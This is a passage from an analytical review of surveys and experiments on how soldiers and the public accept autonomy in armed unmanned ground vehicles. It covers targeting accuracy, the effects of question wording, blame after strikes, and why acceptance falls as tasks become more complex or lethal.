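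These soldiers were mostly content with a machine meant to kill, in a battle between two military forces and with a clear defensive purpose. That result is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to let machines use force. But the soldiers were rating the vehicle's usefulness in a simulator, where nobody could be hurt, and Andersson and colleagues deliberately left ethics out. Only 92 of the 458 dealt directly with the Laykka's commands. The "AI" also had the judgement of a trained officer, which made it more capable than the software armies are likely to get.

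Soldiers often sent ambiguous or incoherent commands, which even the officers playing the AI misunderstood. The operators and observers concluded that a machine would need orders in a fixed format, like a call for artillery fire, giving the location, action, target, weapon, level of autonomy and permission to engage. Andersson and colleagues also advise using AI only for specific, well-defined tasks, and note that some functions don't need it.

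This advice is often relevant to the claim about simple tasks, but it came from watching people fail to explain what they wanted and from interviews with five operators and seven observers, not from a survey of attitudes. The conscripts never had to choose between a well-defined task and a vague one. A fixed format also simplifies only the order. Software that receives a clear order to attack a tank still has to find the tank among trees and smoke and stay away from friendly trenches.

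That last problem came up in the simulation, where a Laykka attacking a tank could blow itself up close enough to kill soldiers on its own side. Andersson and colleagues propose dividing the ground into zones. The AI could attack an identified target without permission in one zone, would need permission in another, and could not attack in a third. A person would set the limits according to the risk in each zone, so the same vehicle's autonomy could change over a short distance.

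### Telling a fighter from a bystander

Soldiers across the studies worry a great deal about whether the machine will pick the right target. Pekarev found that nearly all interviewees doubted AI could reliably tell fighters from civilians, especially in towns, where fighters mix with residents or paint their faces to defeat recognition software. But some also pointed out that tired, frightened soldiers make mistakes, and that a machine might notice things a person would miss.

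The Australian cadets had similar priorities. More than 86% rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as an important risk, followed by safety (83%), loss of human control (75.5%) and problems of accountability (59.4%). Better software might change the minds of cadets who object mainly to poor accuracy, but it would not address objections to the loss of human control.

Mezzacappa and colleagues tried to find out how good the software would have to be. In free-text answers, soldiers wanted it to tell friend from foe with at least 90% accuracy, and some suggested 100% for friendly forces and civilians. In another questionnaire, 22 soldiers stated how confident an AI would have to be before they acted, for three kinds of target (a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) at different stages of an attack. They wanted at least 60% confidence, and the average was between 70% and 80%.

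These numbers would make a poor specification. If an AI's confidence estimates are accurate, it is wrong a quarter of the time when it reports 75% confidence. Soldiers who demand 90% accuracy are unlikely to accept that for opening fire, so the lower figure probably reflects the milder actions in the questionnaire, such as taking a closer look. A designer would need to know how the answers differ by target and stage, which a combined average hides.

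The soldiers who asked for 90% accuracy may also not have realized that half the people such software marks as targets could be civilians. Suppose a street holds 10 fighters and 90 civilians, and the software classifies each group correctly 90% of the time. It will mark nine fighters and nine civilians as targets.

Another pilot questionnaire compared two rules of engagement. Under "weapons tight", soldiers may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Comparing these rules is a promising way to vary how demanding a decision is while keeping the target and weapon the same, but the pilot had only ten participants, too few to support a conclusion.

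### Whether experience makes soldiers more willing

In the Estonian interviews, people who had worked with UGVs were more optimistic about them. Eight of the 18 interviewees had trained as operators or served in units that used UGVs, while the other ten lacked a thorough understanding of robotics and AI. Scepticism was most common among senior officers.

Using the vehicles may have reassured people, or those who already liked robots may have been keener to train on them. If the experienced interviewees were also younger or more junior, age or rank could account for part of the difference. Eighteen interviews are too few to separate these causes, so it would be premature for an army to assume that a week of using a UGV will make its senior officers more accepting of the vehicles.

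A larger Estonian survey statistically examined some of the same influences. For *An Analysis of Factors That Impact the Will of Officers and Cadets*, Saremat (2024) sent an online questionnaire to 702 officers and cadets in the land forces, the headquarters and the military academy, and 344 replied. The journal issue dates from 2021, so the answers are older than the 2024 date suggests. Saremat used the technology acceptance model, a standard theory that people intend to use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use, and added age, perceived risk and a general tendency to trust technology.

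Usefulness, age, trust in technology and ease of use together explained 48% of the variation in willingness to use ground robots. Perceived risk linked ease of use to willingness, presumably because a robot that seems easy to handle also seems less dangerous. The robot's task could account for much of the remaining variation, but Saremat asked only about ground robots in general.

Saremat's result helps make sense of the interviews. Many of Pekarev's interviewees doubted that autonomous systems would be useful. They expected the systems to need more personnel than ordinary forces and would rather have spent the money on conventional equipment. An officer with these doubts would be reluctant to use a UGV even without a moral objection, and a survey of willingness alone would not distinguish this practical reluctance from moral reluctance.

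The Dutch soldiers expected trust to grow gradually through training and shared missions, and to disappear quickly after a failure. The Americans wanted to try a weapon themselves in varied and difficult conditions, or hear from soldiers who had. They also asked for records of its successes and failures and for independent test results. These requests suggest that many soldiers see their current opinions as provisional, which is sensible when few have used the system.

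### How a survey of soldiers can mislead

Much of the difficulty in finding out what soldiers and officers will accept comes from undefined terms. Pekarev deliberately left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined to avoid influencing interviewees' answers, and encouraged them to treat the two as synonyms. This makes conversation easier, but one officer may have been discussing a vehicle that follows a squad while another was thinking of the Terminator films, which came up in the interviews. Researchers can easily avoid this problem by defining the term first. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), 34 staff at a Japanese fire station first read that "autonomous driving" meant that nobody on board had to work the steering wheel or pedals, and then answered questions about it.

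Questions that mix semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems cause similar confusion. Mezzacappa and colleagues admit that their questions did not separate the two well enough and that some were hard to read. Galliott and Wyatt described each robot, but they equate a robot that decides how to use force in predefined areas with a semi-autonomous weapon. No person has to select that robot's targets, so it sounds more like an autonomous weapon as policy defines the term. Reporting that half the cadets accept semi-autonomous weapons would therefore understate what those cadets had agreed to.

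Loaded words in a question can affect people's answers more than the facts it describes. Seven Australian cadets were flatly unwilling to deploy with a robot whose operator controlled every function, although Australian forces already use vehicles with remote-controlled turrets. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve beside such a vehicle, and attribute their answers to the wording.

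Small samples make it easy to mistake chance for agreement. None of the ten practitioners whom Böhm and colleagues consulted picked autonomous attack. But even if one in five of all practitioners would have picked it, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that a random sample of ten would include none of them. The ten were not a random sample either, and Böhm and colleagues warn against generalising from them statistically. Small groups are better for discovering reasons, such as the Dutch soldiers' complaint about robots out of sight, than for measuring how common those reasons are.

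Many respondents are also guessing about machines they have never used. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a survey of experts on military training, five people named autonomous systems they worked with and five said they used none. One respondent was "not a fan of 'on the loop'" and would always prefer a person in the loop. The respondent did not tie this preference to a task, so it could apply equally to a machine gun and a delivery cart.

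The same data can appear under more than one title. Pekarev's interviews appeared first in a journal article, *Attitudes of military personnel towards unmanned ground vehicles (UGV)* (2023), and then in the thesis. *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, 2025) uses the survey of Australian cadets again. A reader counting publications could easily think there are twice as many studies as there are. The answers are also getting old. The Australian and Estonian ones all predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which gave many soldiers their first close look at what unmanned weapons do.

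A better survey is feasible, using a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a case at random to estimate the effect of each one. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, conducted in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, though its subject was AI for strategic decisions. For a UGV, the cases could be an ammunition run, a shot at a target that a soldier has designated, an unarmed search of a building and an armed one. Each case could have a person in, on or out of the loop.

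Such a survey would need about 160 soldiers in each of two comparison groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 55%. The Australian, Finnish and larger Estonian studies all reached enough people for at least one such comparison.

### Who answered what

None of the studies of soldiers tests whether they accept autonomy in simple tasks and reject it in complex ones. Galliott and Wyatt find that willingness falls as autonomy rises. The other studies can only suggest an answer about complexity, except Saremat's, which has no bearing on it.

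| Study | Who was asked | Task | Level of autonomy | Answer | Bearing on simple versus complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galliott and Wyatt | 800+ Australian cadets, 2019 | A combat mission | Four levels, from full operator control to no human input | Refusals rise from 3% to about 47% | Suggestive: the last level also widens the task |
| Pekarev | 18 Estonian officers and other staff, 2021 | Securing a position, using minimal force, identifying targets | Undefined | A robot might secure a position; strong doubt about the other two | Suggests that complexity matters |
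| Saremat | 344 Estonian officers and cadets, journal issue of 2021 | Using ground robots in general | Unspecified | Usefulness, age, trust and ease of use explain 48% of willingness | None |
| van Diggelen and colleagues | 8 soldiers in a Dutch study, published 2023 | Search and rescue with unarmed robots | High, without constant supervision | People should stay responsible and judge triage | Suggests that complexity matters even without a weapon |
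| Mezzacappa and colleagues | Groups of 88, 140, 22 and 10, mostly US soldiers, 2023–24 | Surveillance, detection, identification, engagement | Semi- and full autonomy mixed | More comfort with non-lethal tasks | Suggests that killing matters more |
| Andersson and colleagues | 458 Finnish users, 5 operators and 7 observers, published 2025 | Defence against a mechanised company | Operator control, then an AI played by officers | Users mostly neutral or positive; advice to keep AI to well-defined tasks | Suggestive: the advice came from problems with orders |
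| Böhm and colleagues | 10 military practitioners, published 2026 | Roles from carrying supplies to autonomous attack | Mostly unspecified | Supplies 9, evacuation 5, direct fire 2, autonomous attack 0 | Suggests that killing matters more |

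## Checking what the public will accept

Soldiers may refuse to use an armed UGV, but voters and their representatives can stop an army from buying it. Public opinion may also matter in law, because the Martens Clause in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions prohibits methods of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a US survey experiment, notes that campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite opinion polls as evidence of what the public conscience dictates, although interpretations of the clause differ.

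Surveys can show a ministry which uses of a UGV the public would resist and what might reduce that resistance, but not whether the software recognises a civilian or whether the operator has time to refuse a shot. The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded, as they do in the surveys of soldiers.

### A soldier, a remote-controlled robot and an autonomous one

The early landmark is a 2007 online survey from the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Army. Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. Of the 430 people who gave usable answers, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap. The 116 with none of this experience counted as the general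 public.

Respondents said whether each of the three was acceptable in six roles. Separately, they said whether it was acceptable for each to take human life, within the laws of war, in four kinds of open or covert warfare. The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Use | Soldier | Remote-controlled robot | Autonomous robot | Autonomous robot, military group | Autonomous robot, public group |
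|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91 | 93 | 85 | 85 | 77 |
| Crowd control | 78 | 54 | 30 | 32 | 21 |
| Average of all six roles | 85 | 73 | 51 | 55 | 43 |
| Taking life, average of four situations | 68 | 56 | 33 | 44 | 25 |

Replacing the soldier with an autonomous robot lowers acceptance by 6 percentage points in reconnaissance but by 48 in crowd control. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people object to robots where they expect force against non-combatants. Crowds are also unpredictable, which makes controlling them a complex task. A dislike of machines that kill cannot easily explain the larger drop, because crowd control isn't meant to kill anyone.

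Averaged across the soldier and both robots, reconnaissance was acceptable to 89%, sentry duty to 83%, hostage rescue to 69%, direct combat to 63%, guarding prisoners to 60% and crowd control to 54%. Few military jobs are harder than hostage rescue, so its third place seems to count against complexity as the explanation. But these averages include people's views of human soldiers. When Moshkina and Arkin analysed the roboticists' answers separately, hostage rescue ranked level with reconnaissance for a human soldier, but only level with guarding prisoners for an autonomous robot. The job's complexity may explain why the roboticists were much less happy to leave it to a robot, but so may the risk, since a mistake in a rescue can kill, as it can in triage.

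The last two rows of the table help show how lethality affects acceptance. For both the soldier and the remote-controlled robot, acceptance of taking life is 17 points below the average for the six roles. For the autonomous robot, it is 18 points below. Asking about killing therefore reduced acceptance of the human about as much as acceptance of the machines. Some apparent opposition to killer robots may be opposition to killing, though the two questions also described different settings.

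These percentages probably overstate acceptance. The questions about the autonomous robot assumed that it would operate under the same rules of engagement as a soldier, and so that it could follow them. Respondents had also volunteered, many after seeing the survey advertised in robotics publications or magazines such as *The Economist*. Of the 87 people who didn't finish, 43% stopped at the start of the questions about roles and situations. Moshkina and Arkin think the subject probably made these people uncomfortable. The two researchers considered only the roboticists' answers sound enough for statistical tests, so the public's 43% acceptance is a rough indication from 116 interested people.

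### Nine countries in January 2026

The best recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots*, has a much stronger sample. The polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries to rate from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes during combat, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The lethal uses were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

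In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous weapon lowest. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine did more. The three non-lethal uses scored close together, even though one left AI in control of the drones. Choosing an evacuation route during a battle is arguably harder than finding a road in a satellite image, yet people rated it nearly as high. This suggests that lethality matters more to the public than complexity, although the three uses also differ in other ways.

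The public was also less hostile to the autonomous weapon than its last place suggests. Its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

Older polls found much more opposition. Ipsos, in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents*, reported that 61% of people polled in 26 countries were against these weapons and 22% were in support, with opposition at 54% in Great Britain and 52% in the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) gives almost the same result for 28 countries in December 2020, with 62% opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned that poll.

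Attitudes may have softened, but the questions also differ. The 26-country poll asked about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves "in war". The 2026 survey described a defensive system destroying "enemy units on the battlefield", in a scenario without civilians. That description resembles an armed UGV guarding a trench line but not the same UGV searching a village, so a ministry could not safely use the 2026 result as evidence of public support for the village search.

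People who expected AI to benefit society were much more supportive of its military uses. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for a more hawkish outlook. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower support for the autonomous weapon but had almost no relation to overall support for the six military uses.

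A Hungarian study found a similar link for vehicles. Szikora (2025), in *Who can support the introduction of self-driving military vehicles?*, asked eight main questions about self-driving technology and sorted respondents into negative, cautiously open and technology-friendly clusters. Respondents with confidence in the technology were more open to military uses, and those without that confidence worried more about whether people could control the vehicles. The study is about driving, so it is more useful for predicting reactions to a driverless supply truck than to a gun. It also cannot show whether good experiences with civilian cars would change anyone's mind about military ones.

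### Robots on one's own side

Very few studies examine public views on armed ground vehicles specifically. *Dilemmas of Representation in a Study of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Pekarev, 2023) reports on six focus groups with 53 Estonians in spring 2021, four in Estonian and two in Russian. Participants watched a short video of a Milrem combat UGV engaging a target in a forest, then discussed what such machines should be allowed to do.

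When asked who should defend their country, 22 participants preferred machines, nine preferred soldiers, three wanted both and 19 gave no clear preference. Those who chose machines usually did so to save their fellow citizens' lives. When asked about the enemy's side, 17 preferred soldiers, 16 preferred machines and 20 had no clear preference. Pekarev describes this as a preference for human opponents, whom participants considered more predictable and possibly merciful, but a difference of one person is effectively a tie.

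Pekarev compares the answers with those of attendees at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2016, of whom 55% would rather be defended by an autonomous AI weapon than by their country's sons and daughters, and 66% would rather face human invaders than such a weapon. The Davos question was explicitly about autonomous weapons, but the Estonian question mentioned only "unmanned ground vehicles", and the moderator had already told participants that people controlled the vehicles in the video. Some of the 22 may therefore have wanted remote-controlled vehicles, with Estonian soldiers still deciding when to fire.

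The discussions about decisions are closer to the usual claim about simple and complex tasks. More than half the participants trusted human decisions more. A third favoured the machine's decisions if they were predictable and didn't threaten human life. Pekarev concludes that people would leave mundane decisions to robots and complicated ones to humans, but most of the examples of complicated decisions were also matters of life and death, such as whether to turn off a patient's ventilator. One participant would consider letting a robot decide whether to give a dying person a life-saving injection. Another called machines that decide to end a life immoral. Both decisions are matters of life and death, so perhaps people care whether the machine is trying to save someone or kill them.

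### Approval and blame after a strike

Experiments can show whether autonomy itself changes people's judgement of an attack, which focus groups can't, by giving different people the same story but changing the weapon. *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019) presented Americans with a military strike that killed civilians. The more autonomous the weapon, the less they approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it was. The weapon's autonomy did not change how much they blamed the commanders and operators.

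A later paper, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), contradicts part of this. In its three experiments on a representative sample of the US public, people blamed the drone operator less as the drone became more autonomous. Both results could be right if some of the blame moves up the chain of command. In the Georgia Tech survey, 68% held senior military authorities significantly responsible for a lethal mistake by a remote-controlled robot, and 77% did so for an autonomous one. The share who held the robot's designer responsible rose from about 40% to 71%. Estonian participants also tended to blame whoever gave the order.

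People also blame the machine. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024) reports a University of Essex study, led by the psychologist Rael Dawtry, in which people held a robot more responsible for the same deaths when it was described as more advanced. On this evidence, a ministry that gives the machine more independence shouldn't expect the public to excuse the people who sent it.

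### How far wording changes the answer

Researchers have argued for a decade about how to word survey questions on autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, found in 2013 that about 55% of Americans opposed these weapons. Michael Horowitz then repeated a version of the question but told some people that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, and opposition fell. Carpenter objected to these added assumptions in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Horowitz replied on the same blog in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that a question without context mixes people's views of autonomy with their views of weapons, since a pacifist will oppose weapons whether or not they are autonomous.

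They were partly trying to measure different things. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) says that questions about a specific application help establish whether people would permit it, but can bias surveys about autonomous weapons in general. A ministry considering one armed UGV needs to ask about that vehicle, but it shouldn't present the answers as the public's view of all autonomous weapons.

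Telling people that the machine makes fewer mistakes greatly increases support for it. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 American adults read in June 2022 about a United Nations-backed force planning to strike an insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. They chose between a remote-controlled drone and one that would select its own target. With no information about errors, 7% chose the autonomous drone. When the stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents was the same for both drones, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled. When the stated risk was modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone, the odds rose another tenfold. These ratios imply that support rose from 7% to about 13%, and then to roughly 60%.

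Making the autonomous drone even safer did not significantly increase support for it any further, so a substantial minority still preferred the human pilot. Naming officers who would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference either. In a separate sample of 300, people given no figures guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying its target, compared with 37% for the piloted one. Much of the initial aversion may therefore come from assuming that machines make more mistakes.

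Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* that information about targeting risks affected people similarly in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

These experiments gave respondents assumed error rates. A ministry would have to demonstrate those rates with its own vehicle, around the walls and bystanders found where the vehicle would operate, before it could expect a similar change in opinion. Respondents also had to choose one of the two drones, so their choice doesn't mean they approved of the strike.

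Support also rises when people hear that adversaries are developing the technology. Brookings, an American think tank, found in 2018 that 30% of adult internet users wanted the United States to develop AI for warfare and 39% did not. If adversaries were already doing so, 45% were in favour and 25% against. Opposition fell by almost as much as support rose, while the undecided share barely changed, from 32% to 30%. However, the question was about developing military AI in general, and supporting development to keep up with a rival is a smaller commitment than letting a UGV choose whom to shoot.

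### Where soldiers and civilians agree and differ

Soldiers and civilians are both most comfortable with machines that watch and report, and least comfortable when software decides to use lethal force. Both also worry about whether the software can tell fighters from civilians. The Georgia Tech survey is the only one of these public studies that asked both groups the same questions and reported their answers side by side. Its military respondents were more accepting throughout, with 44% accepting an autonomous robot that takes life, compared with 25% of the public.

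But the military group was also more accepting of soldiers taking life, by 79% to 64%. Replacing the soldier with an autonomous robot lowered acceptance by 35 points among the military and 39 among the public, a small difference for groups of this size. Robotics expertise may also explain some of the difference, because about half the people in the military group had worked in robotics research too.

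Soldiers and civilians differed more clearly in what they noticed. Soldiers in the Dutch and American studies talked about workload, losing sight of the robot and wanting to try it themselves. Civilians in the Estonian groups talked about sparing their own soldiers, about who would answer for a war crime, and about whether a machine could want to defend a country. A better control screen might win over sceptical soldiers without addressing any of the civilians' concerns.

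## Working out why acceptance falls as tasks get harder

People worry about hard tasks whether a soldier or a machine does them, but that doesn't explain why acceptance would fall further for the machine. Several explanations are plausible. Each leads to different predictions, and an army would respond to each differently.

### Errors that add up

A harder task usually involves more judgements, and each one is a chance to go wrong. Suppose a UGV's software makes each judgement correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. It would then get every judgement right in 94% of tasks with three judgements (0.98³) and 78% of tasks with twelve (0.98¹²). To do the longer task as reliably as the shorter one, it would have to make each judgement correctly 99.5% of the time.

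A soldier's mistakes add up in the same way, so the arithmetic explains a special distrust of machines only if people think the machine is at least slightly worse at each step. If a soldier gets each judgement right 98% of the time and the machine 96%, the soldier gets through three judgements without a mistake 94% of the time and the machine 88%. Over twelve judgements the figures are 78% and 61%, so the gap grows from about six points to 17. Someone who expected this could accept the machine for the short task and reject it for the long one without believing that it handles difficult judgements especially badly.

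The judgements in a mission are rarely fully independent. Mud on a camera can spoil all of them, so mistakes cluster in a few missions and more of the others succeed. If all twelve judgements always succeeded or failed together, the success rate would be 98%. As long as each judgement is right 98% of the time overall, the rate can't fall below 76%, because twelve risks of 2% add up to at most 24%. The 78% figure is therefore close to the worst case.

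Bunched errors are more dangerous across a fleet, because vehicles running the same software can all make the same mistake at around the same time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that attackers can feed a neural network altered data that it misidentifies with high confidence, and that this weakness was common to the networks then widely used. An enemy who finds a disguise that fools one UGV could use it against the rest of the fleet.

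A bigger problem is that the 98% may come from tests in easier conditions. The think tank CNAS (2021) notes that an autonomous weapon's ability to fight lawfully may depend on where it operates, what kinds of target it faces and how long it runs by itself. If accuracy drops to 90% among rubble and bystanders, only 28% of tasks that need twelve judgements will be completed without an error. Some of those errors would be harmless, and later checks would catch others, but a commander couldn't count on either.

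In the American drone experiment, evidence that the autonomous drone made fewer mistakes won over many of the people who distrusted it, which suggests that they distrusted it partly because they expected mistakes. Most of the people in *Algorithmic Aversion?* who chose the remote-controlled drone without seeing any error figures gave accuracy or unreliable technology as a reason. But people who guessed that the two drones were equally risky still tended to prefer the remote-controlled one, so expected errors can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also involved only one judgement, whether the people in the camp were insurgents, so it couldn't test whether acceptance falls because errors add up over several judgements. Testing that would require varying the number of judgements in a task, which none of the studies of soldiers or the public did.

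### Judgements nobody can write down beforehand

Acceptance may depend on how well someone can specify a task, and hardly at all on the task's length. For example, "Use no more force than necessary" is a single instruction, but nobody can list in advance every situation it covers. If this explanation is right, people should be content to let a robot make forty routine checks on a parked vehicle, but reluctant to let it decide whether a shouting man at a checkpoint needs restraining. If they were equally reluctant about both when a mistake would do equal harm, that would be evidence against this explanation.

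The Estonian officers' worry about leaving minimal force to a machine has a technical basis. Horowitz and colleagues describe an older kind of AI that follows if-then rules written by people. It works well in predictable settings, as in an airliner's autopilot, but often performs poorly in new situations because it has only the rules it was given.

Newer software learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules, but testing it is difficult. An army can't measure how often the software uses minimal force correctly unless people agree on the right answer in each test case. It could ask a panel of experienced officers to judge filmed incidents, but where the officers disagreed, the army would have no correct answer to score the software against.

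People object to medical software on similar grounds. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites research by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, who found that consumers prefer a doctor's advice because they think an algorithm can't account for what is unique about them. A soldier could likewise object that an armed vehicle's software can't account for what is unique about a village.

### Routine and emergency driving

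A survey of Japanese fire-service staff comes closer than the military studies to changing a job's complexity while keeping the vehicle the same. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* asked 34 people at one station in Himeji to imagine crewing a self-driving ambulance on routine journeys and on emergency calls. On emergency calls, they trusted it less, were less willing to ride in it, thought it less useful for safety and felt more anxious. The changes were moderate, averaging 0.63 times the standard deviation of the individual changes for anxiety and 0.55 times for usefulness for safety.

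Ten of the 34 mentioned the complexity of the emergency, the unpredictable behaviour of other road users or the need for human judgement and experience. Nine doubted that the system would reliably recognise situations and do what was needed. These concerns fit the idea that people distrust machines in tasks that nobody can fully specify.

Ambulances aren't weapons, so a dislike of killing machines can't explain the fall in acceptance. Danger might explain it, because emergency driving is riskier as well as more complex, and the survey can't separate the two. The questionnaire also always asked about routine driving first, which may have led people to rate emergency driving lower by comparison. Only one respondent had ever used a highly automated driving service. The survey covered just 34 people from a single station, so it is a useful parallel for armed UGVs but not strong evidence about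 them.

### Someone to answer for the result

Perhaps people accept machines less as tasks get harder because it becomes less clear who would answer for a mistake. If so, their views of who is to blame should shift with difficulty, and naming a responsible person should make the machines more acceptable.

In the ambulance survey, blame for a crash hardly changed between routine and emergency driving. Thirty of the 34 respondents held the same party mainly responsible in both, and 26 of those 30 gave it exactly the same share of the responsibility. Most respondents named the crew on board (21 for routine driving and 19 for emergencies), even though the questionnaire said that the crew would not have to steer or brake. A change in blame is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall in trust. However, the questionnaire did not describe the crash or say whether the crew could have prevented it,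 and respondents might have answered differently if it had.

The public experiments give this explanation little more support. Naming accountable officers did not significantly change which drone people chose. *Algorithmic Aversion?* also reports a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, in which 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to hold someone morally responsible. Yet people who thought so were no less likely to choose that drone. When people in the main experiment's control group explained their choices, only eight of 216 mentioned responsibility.

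Some people may be willing to hold the machine itself responsible, though that would not provide a person to court-martial. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) described a choice between firing a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and cancelling the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. 72% of respondents were comfortable morally judging an AI that made this choice, and 51% were comfortable judging an autonomous drone that did.

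Responsibility may matter more to the people who would get the blame. One of the Japanese respondents would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash. The survey paper cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a machine they barely control. A soldier supervising a UGV in a building search has more reason to fear being blamed this way than one whose UGV is carrying ammunition. Researchers could test whether this fear lowers acceptance by telling half of a group of soldiers that the commander who sent the vehicle, not its operator, would answer for its mistakes.

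### Complexity standing in for killing

An army's hardest tasks are often lethal, so acceptance may fall because people object to killing rather than to complexity. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about four tasks: simple and non-lethal, complex and non-lethal, simple and lethal, and complex and lethal. The table shows the acceptance each explanation predicts, using invented figures in which 80% of people accept the simple, non-lethal task, and complexity and killing each lower acceptance by 30 percentage points if they matter.

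| Task, with the UGV acting alone | Only complexity matters | Only killing matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry ammunition along a marked track (simple, not lethal) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bring wounded people out of a damaged building (complex, not lethal) | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Fire on any tank that enters a fenced, empty field (simple, lethal) | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Find and shoot gunmen in a damaged building (complex, lethal) | 50% | 50% | 20% |

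If acceptance of the last task fell below 20%, complexity and killing would each be reducing acceptance more when the other was present. People might tolerate a rescue robot that makes mistakes, or an armed robot in an empty field, but not an armed robot that makes mistakes.

The comparison works only if the UGV is equally independent in all four tasks. Firing on a target that a soldier has designated would be unsuitable as the simple lethal task, because the soldier has already made the main decision. Researchers should also give the same error rate for each task, or people will assume a higher one for the building task. They should ask about a soldier doing each task too, since people are also less comfortable with lethal tasks than non-lethal ones when soldiers do them. The rescue is an imperfect non-lethal task because a mistake could lead to a death. Adding a second complex non-lethal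 task with lower stakes, such as mapping an abandoned building, would show whether that risk affects acceptance.

*Beyond Killer Robots* varied lethality but not complexity, and found that more automation lowered support mainly for the lethal uses. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the lethal uses, but slightly more supportive of the non-lethal ones. Killing itself therefore seems to affect the public's views. For the fully autonomous weapon, though, belief in AI's benefits predicted people's ratings about four times as strongly as that moral objection did. The Japanese answers about ambulances suggest that acceptance can also fall with complexity, or at least with danger, when no weapon is involved.

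### Unfamiliar machines and hidden reasons

People may distrust a machine with a hard task because they have never seen it do one, or because they can't tell why it acts as it does. If so, practice with the machine and good explanations of its actions should raise acceptance, most of all for hard tasks. If acceptance fell as steeply among trained operators as among beginners, that would count against this idea.

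The soldiers whom Mezzacappa and colleagues questioned wanted an autonomous weapon to report its status, its conclusions and how it reached them. Some answers indicated that soldiers would have to stay near the system and watch it more closely to be sure it was working, which would defeat much of the purpose of an unmanned vehicle. But a persuasive explanation could encourage automation bias, the tendency to approve what a machine proposes without checking it enough.

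Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes a proposal by Daniel Yurkovich, a US Marine Corps major, to let Marines train their own robots. Each infantry Marine would train the robot's removable AI unit in a video game, then plug it into the real machine. Yurkovich expected Marines to trust behaviour they had helped shape, but the experiment was inconclusive.

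Experience can also lower trust. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* quotes a summary of work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people lost confidence in an algorithm's forecasts faster than in a person's after seeing both make the same mistake. A UGV will probably make more mistakes in harder tasks, and soldiers who practise those tasks with it will see them. Training could therefore make acceptance fall more steeply between easy and hard tasks. Inexperience is also a weak explanation for the ambulance answers, because the same inexperienced people judged both kinds of driving.

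### Distrust of machines in moral decisions

Another explanation is that people accept machines that calculate but not machines that make moral choices, and hard military tasks involve more of those choices. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, reports the main experiments, nine studies with online participants. In most of them, participants read about either a person or a computer making a serious decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that person or computer to make it. The "gap" column is the person's average rating minus the computer's.

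| Decision | Person | Computer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |

People rated the computer lower every time, even when the surgery succeeded. In another study, people also preferred the human officer when the drone strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians, so they weren't simply reacting to bad results.

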